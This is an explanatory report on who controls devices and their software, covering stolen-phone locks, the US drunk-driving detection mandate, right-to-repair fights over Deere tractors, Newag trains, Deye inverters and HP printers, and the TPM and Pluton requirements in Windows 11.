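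In March 2026 the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told the companies he would ask the government to legislate unless they turned anti-theft protection on by default, made stolen phones unusable and gave the police better access to IMEI data. By June Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default, Truder (2026) reported in *Apple and London's Metropolitan Police have a new plan to make stolen*. Away from familiar places, the feature requires the owner's face or fingerprint, not just the passcode, for changes such as resetting the account password. That month the Met announced that it had begun sharing data on stolen phones with Apple. The force still wrote to the home secretary asking for a law that would make companies publish how many stolen phones reconnect.

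Rowley told reporters that thieves or their buyers had been reactivating most stolen phones a few months earlier but now reactivated only a minority. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* reported that phone thefts and robberies fell by 18 per cent, or 14,000, in the year to May 2026, which implies that roughly 64,000 still took place. Most of that year came before the new default. Carey (2026), in *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'*, described a two-year police campaign in Westminster, where the fall was steepest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reported that thefts were at a four-year low by October, after more than 700 arrests in a month. Police work and better locks arrived together, as they had in San Francisco in 2014, and the London figures separate their effects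 no better than San Francisco's did.

### The car that decides whether to drive

Americans objected much more strongly to a different mandate. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which President Biden signed on 15 November 2021, ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write a standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger cars. A system can monitor how someone drives, detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit of 0.08 per cent, or do both. It must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube, and must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. Congress cited 10,142 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2019 and an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

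The law requires no radio link and gives no power to the police, the manufacturer or anyone else outside the car, although opponents called it a kill switch and the former congressman Bob Barr warned of a backdoor for the government. It does not forbid manufacturers to record or transmit what the sensors detect, so concerns about privacy have some basis.

California's phone law came closer to what the critics literally feared, since it required a lock that someone could trigger remotely. But a phone lock acts against whoever has taken the phone, and the owner can decline it. The car's system would act against the driver, usually the owner, and the act provides no way to opt out. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the dashboard would become judge and jury. Mistakes would also matter more than with a phone lock. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips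 a day, so a detector that wrongly stopped one sober driver in a thousand would strand hundreds of thousands of people daily, some of them on the way to a hospital.

Massie twice asked the House of Representatives to block funding for the mandate. He lost by 201 votes to 229 in November 2023 and by 164 to 268 in January 2026, when dozens of Republicans voted against him. Bills to repeal the section also failed to pass. Technical problems have delayed the mandate more than political opposition has. NHTSA published a request for information in January 2024, missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and had not proposed a standard by early 2026. Carmakers will have at least two years to comply once NHTSA issues a standard.

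## Manufacturers' remote disabling and the right-to-repair movement, 2012 to 2026

Americans argued about who controls the software in a car long before Congress asked for systems that detect drunk drivers. In November 2012 about 86 per cent of voters in Massachusetts approved a law that made carmakers offer independent garages the same diagnostic tools and information as their own dealers. In 2014 the carmakers agreed to similar terms nationwide, which spared them a different law in every state. Campaigners then demanded the same "right to repair" from makers of phones, tractors and other machines.

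### How a machine rejects a part

A modern tractor contains a network of small computers called electronic control units, or controllers, each of which monitors or runs a system such as the engine or transmission. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against the tractor maker Deere & Company, a large tractor can have more than 20 of them.

A firmware lock is software that blocks a function until someone with the maker's authority releases it. Parts pairing is a firmware lock that ties a replacement part to one machine. The details vary between makers, but in outline it works like this:

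1. The factory gives a fuel-valve controller the identifier A-4471 and stores that identifier in the tractor's memory.
2. The controller fails, and the farmer bolts on an identical new one with the identifier B-9020.
3. When the tractor next starts, its main controller asks the new part for its identifier and finds B-9020 where it expects A-4471.
4. It records an error and ignores the part, limits the engine to low power or refuses to start.
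5. A technician connects the maker's repair program, which checks that he has an account, downloads the right software for that tractor from the maker's server and installs it. The program also changes the stored identifier to B-9020.
6. At the next start the identifiers match and the tractor works.

Part of step 5 is technically necessary, because a new controller may arrive without the software for that model and the machine may need calibrating before it works properly. But the maker decides who can have the program that does these jobs, and most of the dispute has been about that decision. In *Lloyd Family Farms v. Deere* (2022), farmers complained that even an owner with the skill to replace a transmission could not run the tractor until Deere's software approved the new part.

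### Deere's customers and the copyright exemption

Deere made the full version of its repair program, Service ADVISOR, in about 1999 and provided it only to its dealers. In 2024 dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour, plus travel if they came to the farm. Independent mechanics charged less on average in all but two states, according to a Deere analysis that the FTC obtained. Farmers also complained about waiting for repairs, because a combine harvester that stops during the harvest can cost its owner part of the crop.

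Owners often could not tell in advance whether they needed a dealer. The FTC examined fault codes on 14 families of Deere equipment and found 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of these codes, about 6 per cent, displayed an instruction to call a dealer. A farmer could therefore spend a day on a repair, or pay an independent mechanic to attempt it, before learning that only a dealer could finish it.

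Since 1998, American copyright law has generally forbidden people to break digital locks on copyrighted work, including the software in a tractor. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. When campaigners asked for one covering vehicles, Deere objected that a buyer owned the tractor but had only an implied licence to use its software.

In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress allowed owners to break the software locks on cars and tractors to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them. The exemption took effect a year later. Owners had to do the work themselves until the Librarian removed that condition in 2018. They also had to know how to write the software to break the locks, because a separate rule bans the sale of lock-breaking tools and the Librarian has no power to waive it.

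Deere also introduced a licence agreement in October 2016 that barred customers from modifying the software or doing most kinds of repair, so a farmer who relied on the exemption could still breach the contract. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that some American farmers were using unofficial copies of Deere's software from Ukraine and other parts of eastern Europe.

### Promises in place of laws

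In 2017 Deere began offering owners a reduced version of its program, Customer Service ADVISOR. This version could read some fault codes but could not reprogram a controller, so it could not complete the pairing step. By 2025 it cost $3,160 for the first year. One Deere employee expected nearly all customers to find the price prohibitive, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". In 2018 trade groups for equipment makers and dealers promised to provide repair tools by 2021, which eased the pressure for state laws.

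In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest American farmers' organisation. Deere agreed to give farmers and independent mechanics access to manuals and diagnostic tools on fair and reasonable terms. In return, the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair laws that went further. No outside body enforced the memorandum, and Deere could withdraw if such a law passed, as one did in Colorado three months later.

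The memorandum gave farmers little they could not already buy. According to the FTC, Deere maintained that the memorandum required only the reduced program. 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly* reported that the FTC also accused Deere of using the memorandum to block state bills that would have required the full program.

### The Commission's suit

Farm Action, a campaign group, says a complaint it filed with other farm organisations in 2022 helped prompt the FTC's investigation of Deere. On 15 January 2025 the FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued the company, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the suit the following month. They accused Deere of monopolising repairs that require its full repair software, a market in which its dealers had a 100 per cent share.

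The FTC based its argument about motive on parts sales. Dealers nearly always fitted Deere's own parts, which cost more than generic ones, while farmers and independent mechanics used them much less often. A Deere executive said that when a machine came into the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine". The quotations are strong evidence that Deere knew it profited from the restrictions, but the FTC's lawyers chose them, and the case ended before a court could hear Deere's explanation.

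The commissioners had voted 3–2 to sue. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted against, said the FTC lacked the evidence to be confident of winning, according to International Rental News' *John Deere responds to lawsuit from US Federal Trade Commission regarding 'self-repair'*. President Trump took office five days after the suit was filed and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman, but the case continued. Deere asked the court to reject it on the pleadings, without examining evidence, and lost, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert*.

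Deere said it had supported self-repair for decades. On the day of the suit, John Deere (2025) announced that it was testing a new tool that would let customers and independent technicians reprogram its controllers, the main function it had withheld. The FTC had already been investigating and states were passing laws, so the timing suggests that Deere expected to have to give up the restriction anyway.

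### Two settlements

On 8 July 2026 Deere settled with the FTC and the five states without admitting or denying their allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would make it give owners and independent repairers, for ten years, resources equivalent to those its dealers have. They would be able to:

- replace a controller and install its software, which includes pairing the new part;
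- disable and reset any electronic lock or immobiliser that prevents a repair;
- restart a machine that has shut down because of a fault in its emissions system;
- do the reprogramming offline, from the end of 2026.

Deere must make any new repair tool available to owners once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. The price must be fair and reasonable, taking into account what dealers pay and what owners can afford. Deere must also tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

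Under the order, Deere can keep pairing parts, and its software will still control which parts a tractor accepts, but owners will be able to use that software. A few models have engines from another company, which the public version of the order does not name, and Deere needs that company's approval to release some functions for them. The order also expires after ten years unless a court extends it. Deere estimates that a combine lasts 17 years on average, so one bought today will probably still be working then.

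The order will have the force of law only when Judge Iain Johnston signs it. In August, Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* reported that the case was still pending and that Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime. Two Republican commissioners settled the case, which three Democrats had started. Ferguson defended his change of position by saying he had objected to the timing of the suit, which he thought had interrupted settlement talks.

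Farmers had also sued Deere in 2022. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $99 million to people who had bought repairs for large machines from Deere or its dealers since January 2018. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) put the number of buyers at well over 200,000, so the average payment would be less than $500 before lawyers' fees. Lawyers for the farmers and Deere later agreed that the access terms in the two settlements meant the same thing. According to News From The States, the settlement's website values that access at between $293.9 million and $648 million, an estimate that helps justify the deal.

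Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, objected that the money was inadequate. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reported that the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval, with objections due by 4 December and a final hearing on 19 January 2027.

The cost of the restrictions to farmers is uncertain. US PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, estimated in 2023 that farmers could save up to $1.2 billion a year without the restrictions, a figure that DRG News (2025) repeated. The group extrapolated from a survey of a few dozen farmers, who may have responded because they were unhappy. In October 2026 the FTC and the Department of Agriculture began a wider inquiry into how farmers buy and repair equipment, with comments open until 7 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *DE, CNH,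 CAT, AGCO Stocks Slump*.

### Trains that stopped after servicing

Deere's customers knew about its restrictions, but a Polish railway company discovered a lock only because its trains stopped working. Koleje Dolnośląskie, which runs regional trains in Lower Silesia, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul its electric trains made by Newag. In 2022 SPS reassembled the first trains according to the manual, but they would not move, and their computers reported no fault.

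SPS hired three members of a hacking group, Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers. They reported finding conditions that would immobilise a train, including:

- a stay of about ten days at a location whose coordinates matched a workshop belonging to one of Newag's competitors;
- the replacement of a component with one that had a different serial number;
- a long period without normal running.

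The researchers also found that a particular sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released the lock. The trains ran again after the researchers used what they had learned. When the group published its findings in December 2023, it said it had found similar code in most of the trains it had examined, including some belonging to other operators.

Newag denied installing any such locks. It suggested that outsiders had tampered with the software, asked the railway regulator to consider withdrawing the affected trains as unsafe, and sued SPS and the researchers over copyright and unfair competition. SPS had a commercial interest in the findings, since it competes with Newag for maintenance work. But Newag's explanation does not easily account for the code in other operators' trains, because a workshop trying to frame Newag would have had to plant it there as well. The physical evidence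 that the trains contained locks is strong, but the code alone cannot show who ordered them.

Newag's alleged lock needed no outside command. The train's own software would stop it when certain conditions were met, so unplugging the modem would not have prevented this.

### Inverters that refused to run

In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not permitted there. Reuters later linked the shutdown to a commercial dispute. Deye's American partner, Sol-Ark, had exclusive rights to the U.S. market and sold Deye-made inverters under its own brand. The affected owners had bought Deye-branded units through other channels, often at a lower price.

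Sol-Ark denied switching the inverters off. Deye said the units were not certified for the American market and that an automatic authorisation check had triggered the message. That may be accurate, since equipment connected to the grid does need safety certification, but the check also protected the exclusive deal. It is unclear how many inverters stopped.

Deye could enforce its agreement with a distributor by disabling equipment owned by people who had not signed it, some of whom relied on the equipment for electricity. Whether anyone triggered the shutdown manually therefore matters less than it seems. People who feared Chinese inverters were worried that a government would order a shutdown in a crisis, but this one arose from a trade dispute.

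### Printers that reject cartridges

Printer locks usually check for a brand of cartridge rather than one particular cartridge. The manufacturer puts a small chip on each ink cartridge, and the printer will not print unless the chip gives an acceptable response. Other companies make chips that imitate this response. The manufacturer can then change the check in a firmware update so that cartridges with those chips stop working.

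On 13 September 2016, firmware that HP had supplied months earlier made many OfficeJet printers reject third-party ink cartridges. The printers reported damaged or missing cartridges, so some owners believed that their ink was faulty. The EFF asked HP to reverse the change and collected more than 10,000 signatures. Within two weeks HP apologised for explaining the feature badly and offered an update that removed it from those models. HP kept the feature, which it called dynamic security, in other printers and later described it more openly on the packaging.

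Regulators and courts punished the lack of disclosure more than the lock itself. HP paid $1.5 million to settle an American class action, and in 2020 Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million, mainly for failing to tell buyers clearly about the restriction. A customer who knows about the lock before buying can choose another printer or factor in the price of ink. Farmers could not estimate their costs as easily, because nobody can predict which parts of a tractor will break in the next 17 years.

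### The tractors from Melitopol

Remote disabling had a much better reception in May 2022, when CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The dealer's staff tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely, so the thieves could not start them.

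Many people who disliked Deere's repair restrictions were delighted. The lock helped the dealer, who owned the machines, against the thieves, much as Activation Lock helps the owner of a stolen phone. The report relied on an unnamed contact in Melitopol, who also said that the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock and could sell the machines for parts anyway.

Doctorow, who had criticised trusted computing twenty years earlier, warned against taking comfort in the story. He argued that if a dealer could disable a tractor in Chechnya, anyone who broke into the system or could give Deere orders could do the same to farmers anywhere. The worry is reasonable, but it does not show that the Melitopol dealer should have gone without the lock. A lock that only the owner could operate would have stopped the same thieves without letting Deere use it against a customer.

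### The makers' reasons

Manufacturers defend repair restrictions mainly on grounds of safety, emissions, theft and intellectual property. The FTC asked companies and repairers for evidence, and reported to Congress in May 2021 that it had found "scant evidence" to support these justifications. Two months later the commissioners unanimously adopted a policy of stricter enforcement, which Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026) says is still in effect.

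Bad repairs can be dangerous. In 2011 an iPhone began to smoke on an Australian passenger flight, and investigators found that an unauthorised repairer had misplaced a screw, which punctured the battery. But justifying a restriction on independent repair would require evidence that independent repairers are worse than authorised ones, and a single accident is not enough to show that. Repairers are also more likely to make such mistakes without the manufacturer's manual.

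The security argument is stronger for remote access. In 2020 Massachusetts voters extended their car repair law to data that vehicles send wirelessly. In June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers not to comply, because criminals could use open remote access to steer or brake many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a version that requires the repairer to be near the car. This removed most of the danger, since an attacker would have to approach each car. HP has made a similar argument about ink cartridges, saying that their chips could carry malicious code. A researcher working for its bug-finding programme had demonstrated such an attack, but HP did not cite any case of a criminal using one.

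The risk of emissions tampering is a poor reason to withhold repair tools from owners, because repair and tampering need different tools. Owners do tamper with engines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2020 that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. However, a tool that installs the maker's own approved software does not remove those controls, and the Federal Trade Commission noted that dealers using Deere's program could not alter the files either. Deere's staff knew of EPA guidance that emissions repair tools available to dealers should also be available to owners. One dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and a Deere employee described the Clean Air Act as the company's strategy against such laws. These remarks cast doubt on Deere's sincerity,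 though insincerity alone would not make its argument wrong.

Theft prevention is the best justification for parts pairing, which makes the screen and camera of a locked phone less valuable to thieves. Pairing also hurts recyclers who take parts from phones that were not stolen. In 2024 Apple announced a partial solution that allowed repairers to use genuine parts from old iPhones but restricted parts from phones that were still locked or marked as lost. A manufacturer can therefore block stolen parts without blocking every part it did not sell for that device.

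Deere has a legitimate interest in keeping its source code secret, but repairers rarely need it. A dealer's technician installs a finished file without seeing how it works, and an independent technician could do the same. The settlement requires Deere to allow this and lets it keep its intellectual property. Deere accepted these terms for ten years and said they preserved its ability to support safety and innovation (Power Progress, *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute*, 2026), so it is hard to see why the same access would have been unsafe in 2023.

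### What the laws require

In 2022, New York passed the first American right-to-repair law covering consumer electronics in general, but it exempted farm machinery and all devices sold before July 2023. Later laws differ mainly in whether they only require manufacturers to supply the means of repair or also forbid locks that prevent it.

| Law | Applies from | Covers | Rule on locks and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
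| Colorado, farm equipment | January 2024 | Tractors and other farm machines | Makers must supply parts, software and tools, including what owners need to reset electronic locks |
| California | July 2024 | Consumer electronics and appliances | Parts, tools and manuals for up to seven years; no ban on pairing |
| Oregon | January 2025 | Consumer electronics | No pairing that blocks a working part, reduces performance or shows misleading warnings |
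| EU rules on phones | June 2025 | Smartphones and tablets | Professional repairers must get the software that makes paired parts work |
| Washington; Colorado, electronics | January 2026 | Consumer electronics; in Colorado also some business equipment | Restrictions on pairing similar to Oregon's |
| EU repair directive | July 2026 | Phones, washing machines, refrigerators and some other goods | No hardware or software that impedes repair without a legitimate and objective reason |
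| Texas | September 2026 | Consumer electronics | Parts, tools and manuals; no ban on pairing |

Oregon's ban on using software to block replacement parts, the first of its kind, applies only to products first made and sold after 2024. Apple opposed it, saying that it would be unsafe to make phones accept parts of unknown origin. In 2021, repairers found that replacing the screen of an iPhone 13 disabled its face recognition, and Apple removed the restriction in a software update after they complained. Under the law, owners of covered products do not have to rely on the manufacturer to remove such restrictions.

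The European directive is broader in principle, since it forbids both contract terms and technical measures that impede repair, and protects the use of second-hand and compatible parts. But it makes an exception for legitimate reasons, including protecting intellectual property, so courts will have to decide how far the ban applies. Its list of goods does not include tractors, trains, solar inverters or printers. A separate regulation has required tractor makers in the EU to share repair information with independent mechanics since 2016, and the FTC cited Deere's practice in other countries as evidence that the company could do the same in the United States.

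All these laws concern repairing broken machines. A manufacturer that switches off a working machine, as happened to Deye's customers, may violate consumer or computer-crime law, but a right to spare parts and manuals would not enable the owner to turn it back on.

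## The Windows 11 TPM requirement and Microsoft Pluton, 2020 to 2026

On 24 June 2021 Microsoft announced Windows 11 and required version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to run it. This put hundreds of millions of working PCs on course to stop getting security updates, a problem that a right to spare parts does not solve. Before the announcement, most owners had been able to ignore the TPM, the security component at the centre of the trusted computing dispute of 2002.

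### From option to condition

Microsoft had tried earlier to put the chip in every PC. According to TechRadar's *Hardware vendors can avoid TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 if needed*, it planned to require TPM 2.0 from Windows 8.1 onwards, but made it optional after hardware makers objected. From 28 July 2016, however, Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* required manufacturers to ship every new model with TPM 2.0 switched on. TechRepublic's *Windows 11* (2021) gives 2018 as the date for China.

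Until then, TPMs had been mostly on business PCs, according to CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016). Because the rule applied to manufacturers, buyers had little reason to notice it, and by 2021 most recent PCs had the chip. The main exception was PCs that people had built themselves. Most motherboards sold for home-built PCs came with the TPM turned off, according to Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC*.

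Windows 11 also required Secure Boot, which lets a PC start up only from software signed with a key its firmware trusts, and a processor on Microsoft's approved list. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021), published four days after the announcement, started the list at Intel's eighth generation (2017) and AMD's Zen 2 (2019). Microsoft also withdrew PC Health Check, a program that had told many owners their PC failed the requirements without adequately explaining why.

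The TPM got most of the blame when PCs failed to qualify for Windows 11, but the processor list excluded more of them. Microsoft said that every processor on the list had a built-in TPM, so a PC that met the processor rule could almost always meet the TPM rule, sometimes after a settings change. Dropping the TPM requirement alone would therefore have made few more PCs eligible. The processor list also excluded PCs that met the TPM rule. For example, Microsoft required laptop models launched in early 2017 with seventh-generation Intel processors to have TPM 2.0, but they could not officially run Windows 11.

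After two months of testing, Microsoft added a few seventh-generation Intel processors to the list of chips Windows 11 supports, but no more AMD processors. One of the additions was the chip in the Surface Studio 2, an expensive desktop that Microsoft was still selling.

### The evidence for the new rules

Microsoft claimed in its June post that a combination of security features "has been shown to reduce malware by 60% on tested devices". These included Secure Boot, disk encryption and virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest. Microsoft did not describe the test or say how much the TPM contributed. It also did not require people who upgraded to turn on virtualization-based security, so a PC could meet every requirement and still lack some of the protection behind the claimed reduction.

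In August 2021, Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements and the PC Health Check* reported that, among PCs in the company's testing programme, those below the requirements had 52 per cent more crashes in the core of the operating system, while those that met them had a "99.8% crash free experience". If that means two in every thousand supported PCs crashed, about three in every thousand unsupported ones did. Microsoft attributed reliability largely to well-maintained drivers, the programs that operate a PC's hardware, and the TPM plays no role in maintaining them.

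The same post reported 67 per cent fewer break-ins at organisations that had replaced old login methods with passwordless or multi-factor ones. This supports using better login methods, which do not always need a TPM. Microsoft also cited 8.2 trillion signals from its threat monitoring, but that figure measures how much Microsoft observes, not how many attacks a TPM would stop.

The better argument for the TPM, which did not depend on these numbers, was that it keeps encryption keys safer than the disk does. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop only if the thief cannot get the key. A TPM can also hold a login secret that works only on that machine, so a criminal who tricks the owner into revealing her PIN cannot use it on another computer. Microsoft preferred version 2.0 because the older standard allowed only SHA-1, a hash function that governments and companies were abandoning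 as too weak.

Windows 11 can work without a TPM. Microsoft let manufacturers apply to leave it out of special-purpose and custom-ordered machines, according to TechRadar. In 2021, OnMSFT's *Microsoft updates Windows 11 minimum specs* reported that people could install the system on unsupported PCs themselves, though Microsoft did not promise them updates. In 2024, Microsoft made both the TPM and Secure Boot optional in an edition for cash machines, shop tills and similar equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 LTSC 2024 arrives making TPM and Secure Boot optional*. The requirement was therefore a policy that Microsoft could have relaxed for households, but Hosking (2024), in *TPM 2.0* on Microsoft's blog for administrators, called it a "non-negotiable standard".

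### Working computers without updates

Windows 10 support ended on 14 October 2025. PCs that could not upgrade kept working, but newly discovered flaws in their software would go unfixed unless the owner found another source of updates.

The number of PCs affected is uncertain. *The end of Windows 10 support*, by the research firm Canalys, put it at 240 million, assuming that about a fifth of the PCs in use would become electronic waste because they could not run Windows 11. The Irish Times' *Microsoft ending support for Windows 10 could send 240m PCs to landfills* (2023) added a weight of 480 million kilograms, or 2 kilograms per PC, which is about right for a laptop but too little for most desktops. Two months earlier, US PIRG had warned that owners might scrap up to 400 million PCs, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

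Both figures multiply an estimated share by an estimated total, and assume that owners will throw away PCs that cannot upgrade. Many owners kept using theirs. Sims, in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*, relayed figures from a Dell earnings call that around a billion PCs were still on Windows 10 at the end of 2025, and that hundreds of millions of them could not upgrade. Dell's estimate at least postdates the deadline, but Dell profits when people replace old PCs. Canalys had a better argument about the PCs in good condition that companies pass on. ITPro's *Windows 10 end of life could prompt torrent of e-waste* quoted the firm as saying that incompatibility "massively reduces their value for refurbishing and reselling".

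In October 2023 US PIRG delivered a petition with about 20,000 signatures asking Microsoft to extend support for Windows 10. In August 2025 Lawrence Klein, a Californian with two Windows 10 laptops, sued Microsoft in San Diego. He accused the company of forcing people to buy new PCs to strengthen its own position in AI, and asked the court to order free updates until Windows 10 ran on less than a tenth of all Windows PCs. The next month Consumer Reports also asked Microsoft's chief executive to extend support.

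Microsoft made concessions in stages, beginning in 2023 with a promise of extra updates for an annual fee. In 2024 it set the price for households at $30, for one year only, and in June 2025 it added two free options. Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, objected to one of these, which required people to sync their settings to Microsoft's online service. It argued that tying essential security fixes to another Microsoft product might breach the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own services. In September 2025 Microsoft dropped the requirement in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

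In June 2026 it gave households everywhere another year, with no formal announcement. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027* (2026) spotted the new date in a support document and got Microsoft to confirm it. The terms are now:

| Who | Price or condition | Updates until |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | From $61 per device for the first year, rising each year | Up to three years, to October 2028 |
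| Households outside the European Economic Area | $30, or 1,000 points from Microsoft's reward scheme, or syncing settings to Microsoft | 12 October 2027 (originally 13 October 2026) |
| Households inside it | Free, with a Microsoft sign-in at least every 60 days | 12 October 2027 (originally 13 October 2026) |

The newest version of Windows 11, which Microsoft opened to all eligible PCs on 28 October 2026, still requires TPM 2.0 and adds no new hardware requirements, according to Tamindir's *Windows 10 Bilgisayarlar Artık Doğrudan Windows 11 26H2'ye Geçebiliyor*. About one in four Windows PCs still ran Windows 10 that November, according to StatCounter figures in *Поддержка устаревшей версии Windows 11 прекращена* (2026). That share is well above Klein's threshold.

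### Control and identification

Extra updates help people whose PCs cannot upgrade, but not owners who can upgrade and object to the TPM itself. These owners complain, among other things, that the chip lets companies enforce rules on other people's machines and can identify those machines.

Windows activation is a current example of the control that critics complained about. Large organisations run their own activation servers, which approve their copies of Windows without each PC contacting Microsoft. Pirates imitate these servers. Starting with the next long-term release of Windows Server, Microsoft will require activation servers to prove they are genuine with an attestation from their TPM, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows enterprise activation security* (2026) reported. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* interpreted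 the change as licence enforcement. The TPM only signs a report and Windows refuses the activation, so this is not the search for pirated software that Ross Anderson originally predicted, but Microsoft is still using hardware that its customers bought to limit copying. The rule applies to activation servers and does not involve the TPMs in home PCs.

Identification matters most at work, where employers can use Microsoft's services to let a computer open company documents only after its TPM has attested to its settings. Microsoft says that these checks validate "both the identity, as well as the platform", which is what a company checking its own laptops wants. Websites rarely request such a report from home users. In 2023, Google engineers proposed a standard way for sites to request one, called Web Environment Integrity. Rival browser makers and campaigners objected that sites could use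 it to block browsers they did not like, much as Seth Schoen of the EFF had objected twenty years earlier. Google dropped the plan in November 2023.

Households that wanted Windows 10 updates had to identify themselves more directly. Enrolment requires a Microsoft account, which Microsoft then links to the update licence, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026). People who had always used their PC without an account had to sign in to one, and direct anonymous attestation cannot hide a customer's identity from Microsoft once they log in.

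### Games

Online games gave home users a reason besides upgrading Windows to turn on the TPM and Secure Boot. Riot Games required both for *Valorant* players on Windows 11 from 2021. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* followed in 2025, and a WinFuture headline described the *Battlefield* rule as forcing players to comply.

Cheating programs that let a player see through walls or aim automatically try to load before the game's anti-cheat software, so that they can hide from it. A local check is weak protection, because a cheat that loads early enough can fake the result. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, therefore moved the check to a distant server. In outline:

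1. The TPM signs its record of the PC's start-up, which also shows whether Secure Boot is on.
2. Microsoft's attestation service checks the signature and the settings.
3. Activision's servers use the result to decide whether the player may join.

Schoen had conceded that his owner override could not stop this kind of cheating. Honest players are one of the few groups of private owners with a reason to want attestation, because it restricts their opponents. But Christian Buhl, the technical director of *Battlefield 6*, said he wished the game did not need Secure Boot, because it prevented some people from playing. Anti-cheat software can also read the permanent key in the TPM. A publisher that stored this key could ban a machine as well as an account, and two publishers that compared their stored keys could recognise the same player.

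### Pluton

On 17 November 2020, seven months before it announced Windows 11, Microsoft presented Pluton with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as a successor to the separate TPM chip. Pluton is a security processor inside the main processor. The chip makers build it and Microsoft writes its firmware. Microsoft had developed the technology for the Xbox, partly to stop console owners from running copied games, and for Azure Sphere, its platform for small connected devices.

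Putting the TPM inside the processor removes an attack on disk encryption. When BitLocker relies on a separate TPM and asks for no PIN at start-up, a thief can do this:

1. He turns on the stolen laptop. The start-up software is unaltered, so the TPM's register holds the right value.
2. The TPM sends the disk key to the processor over wires on the motherboard.
3. A probe on those wires records the key.
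4. He removes the disk and decrypts it on another computer.

In 2024 a researcher who uses the name stacksmashing read the BitLocker key from the wiring between the TPM and the processor of an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, with equipment that cost less than $10. Pluton prevents this attack because it is inside the processor, so the key does not cross exposed wires. The firmware TPMs that Intel and AMD already built into their processors also keep the key off the motherboard. On computers with a separate TPM chip, a start-up PIN stops the attack because the TPM will not release the key without the PIN.

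Pluton's main novelty was that Microsoft supplied its firmware updates. After the 2017 flaws in Intel's Management Engine, owners had to wait for each PC maker to adapt Intel's fix. According to Microsoft, Pluton loads its firmware from the motherboard when the PC starts, and Windows then loads a newer version if Windows Update has delivered one. This makes ordinary owners much more likely to get a fix in time.

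Microsoft says that updates also allow new features "to be delivered over time", so PC buyers cannot know everything that Pluton will eventually do. Microsoft has since rebuilt the firmware on Tock, an open-source operating system written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. That should mean fewer flaws, but owners still cannot replace the firmware with their own version. Pluton thus raises the same complaint that critics had made about the engines from Intel and AMD, except that Microsoft, rather than the chip maker, controls the firmware.

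### A ThinkPad that would not start Linux

The first PCs with Pluton, including Lenovo's AMD-based ThinkPad Z13, reached buyers in 2022. That July, Matthew Garrett, a developer who had worked for years on Linux and Secure Boot, reported that his Z13 would not start Linux from a USB stick. Many people concluded that Pluton was blocking other operating systems.

Secure Boot had stopped Linux from starting on the Z13. Microsoft signs Windows with one key and other companies' start-up software, including the small program that starts most versions of Linux, with another. PC firmware normally trusted both, but Lenovo left the second key untrusted on the Z13 because Microsoft required this default on "secured-core" PCs, a category with stricter security rules. Owners could set the firmware to trust the second key from the start-up menu, after which Linux ran. Pluton was not involved, and Lenovo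 had shipped it switched off.

Garrett had argued in January that Pluton was not then a threat to software freedom, though a later version could become one. His discovery did support the complaint that Microsoft had used its requirements for PC makers to make competitors' software harder to start. People who blamed Pluton for this had the wrong component, because Lenovo had already switched it off and the problem remained.

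### Reluctant manufacturers

Microsoft let PC makers use Pluton as the TPM, use it for other security tasks alongside a separate TPM, or ship it turned off (Microsoft, 2022).

Lenovo shipped its 2022 ThinkPads with Pluton off by default and let owners turn it on. Dell said Pluton did not fit its approach to hardware security or its requirements for its most secure business PCs. Intel had joined Microsoft in announcing Pluton, but left it out of its processors until the Core Ultra 200V series of 2024. AMD built it into the Ryzen 6000 series and later ones, next to its own security processor.

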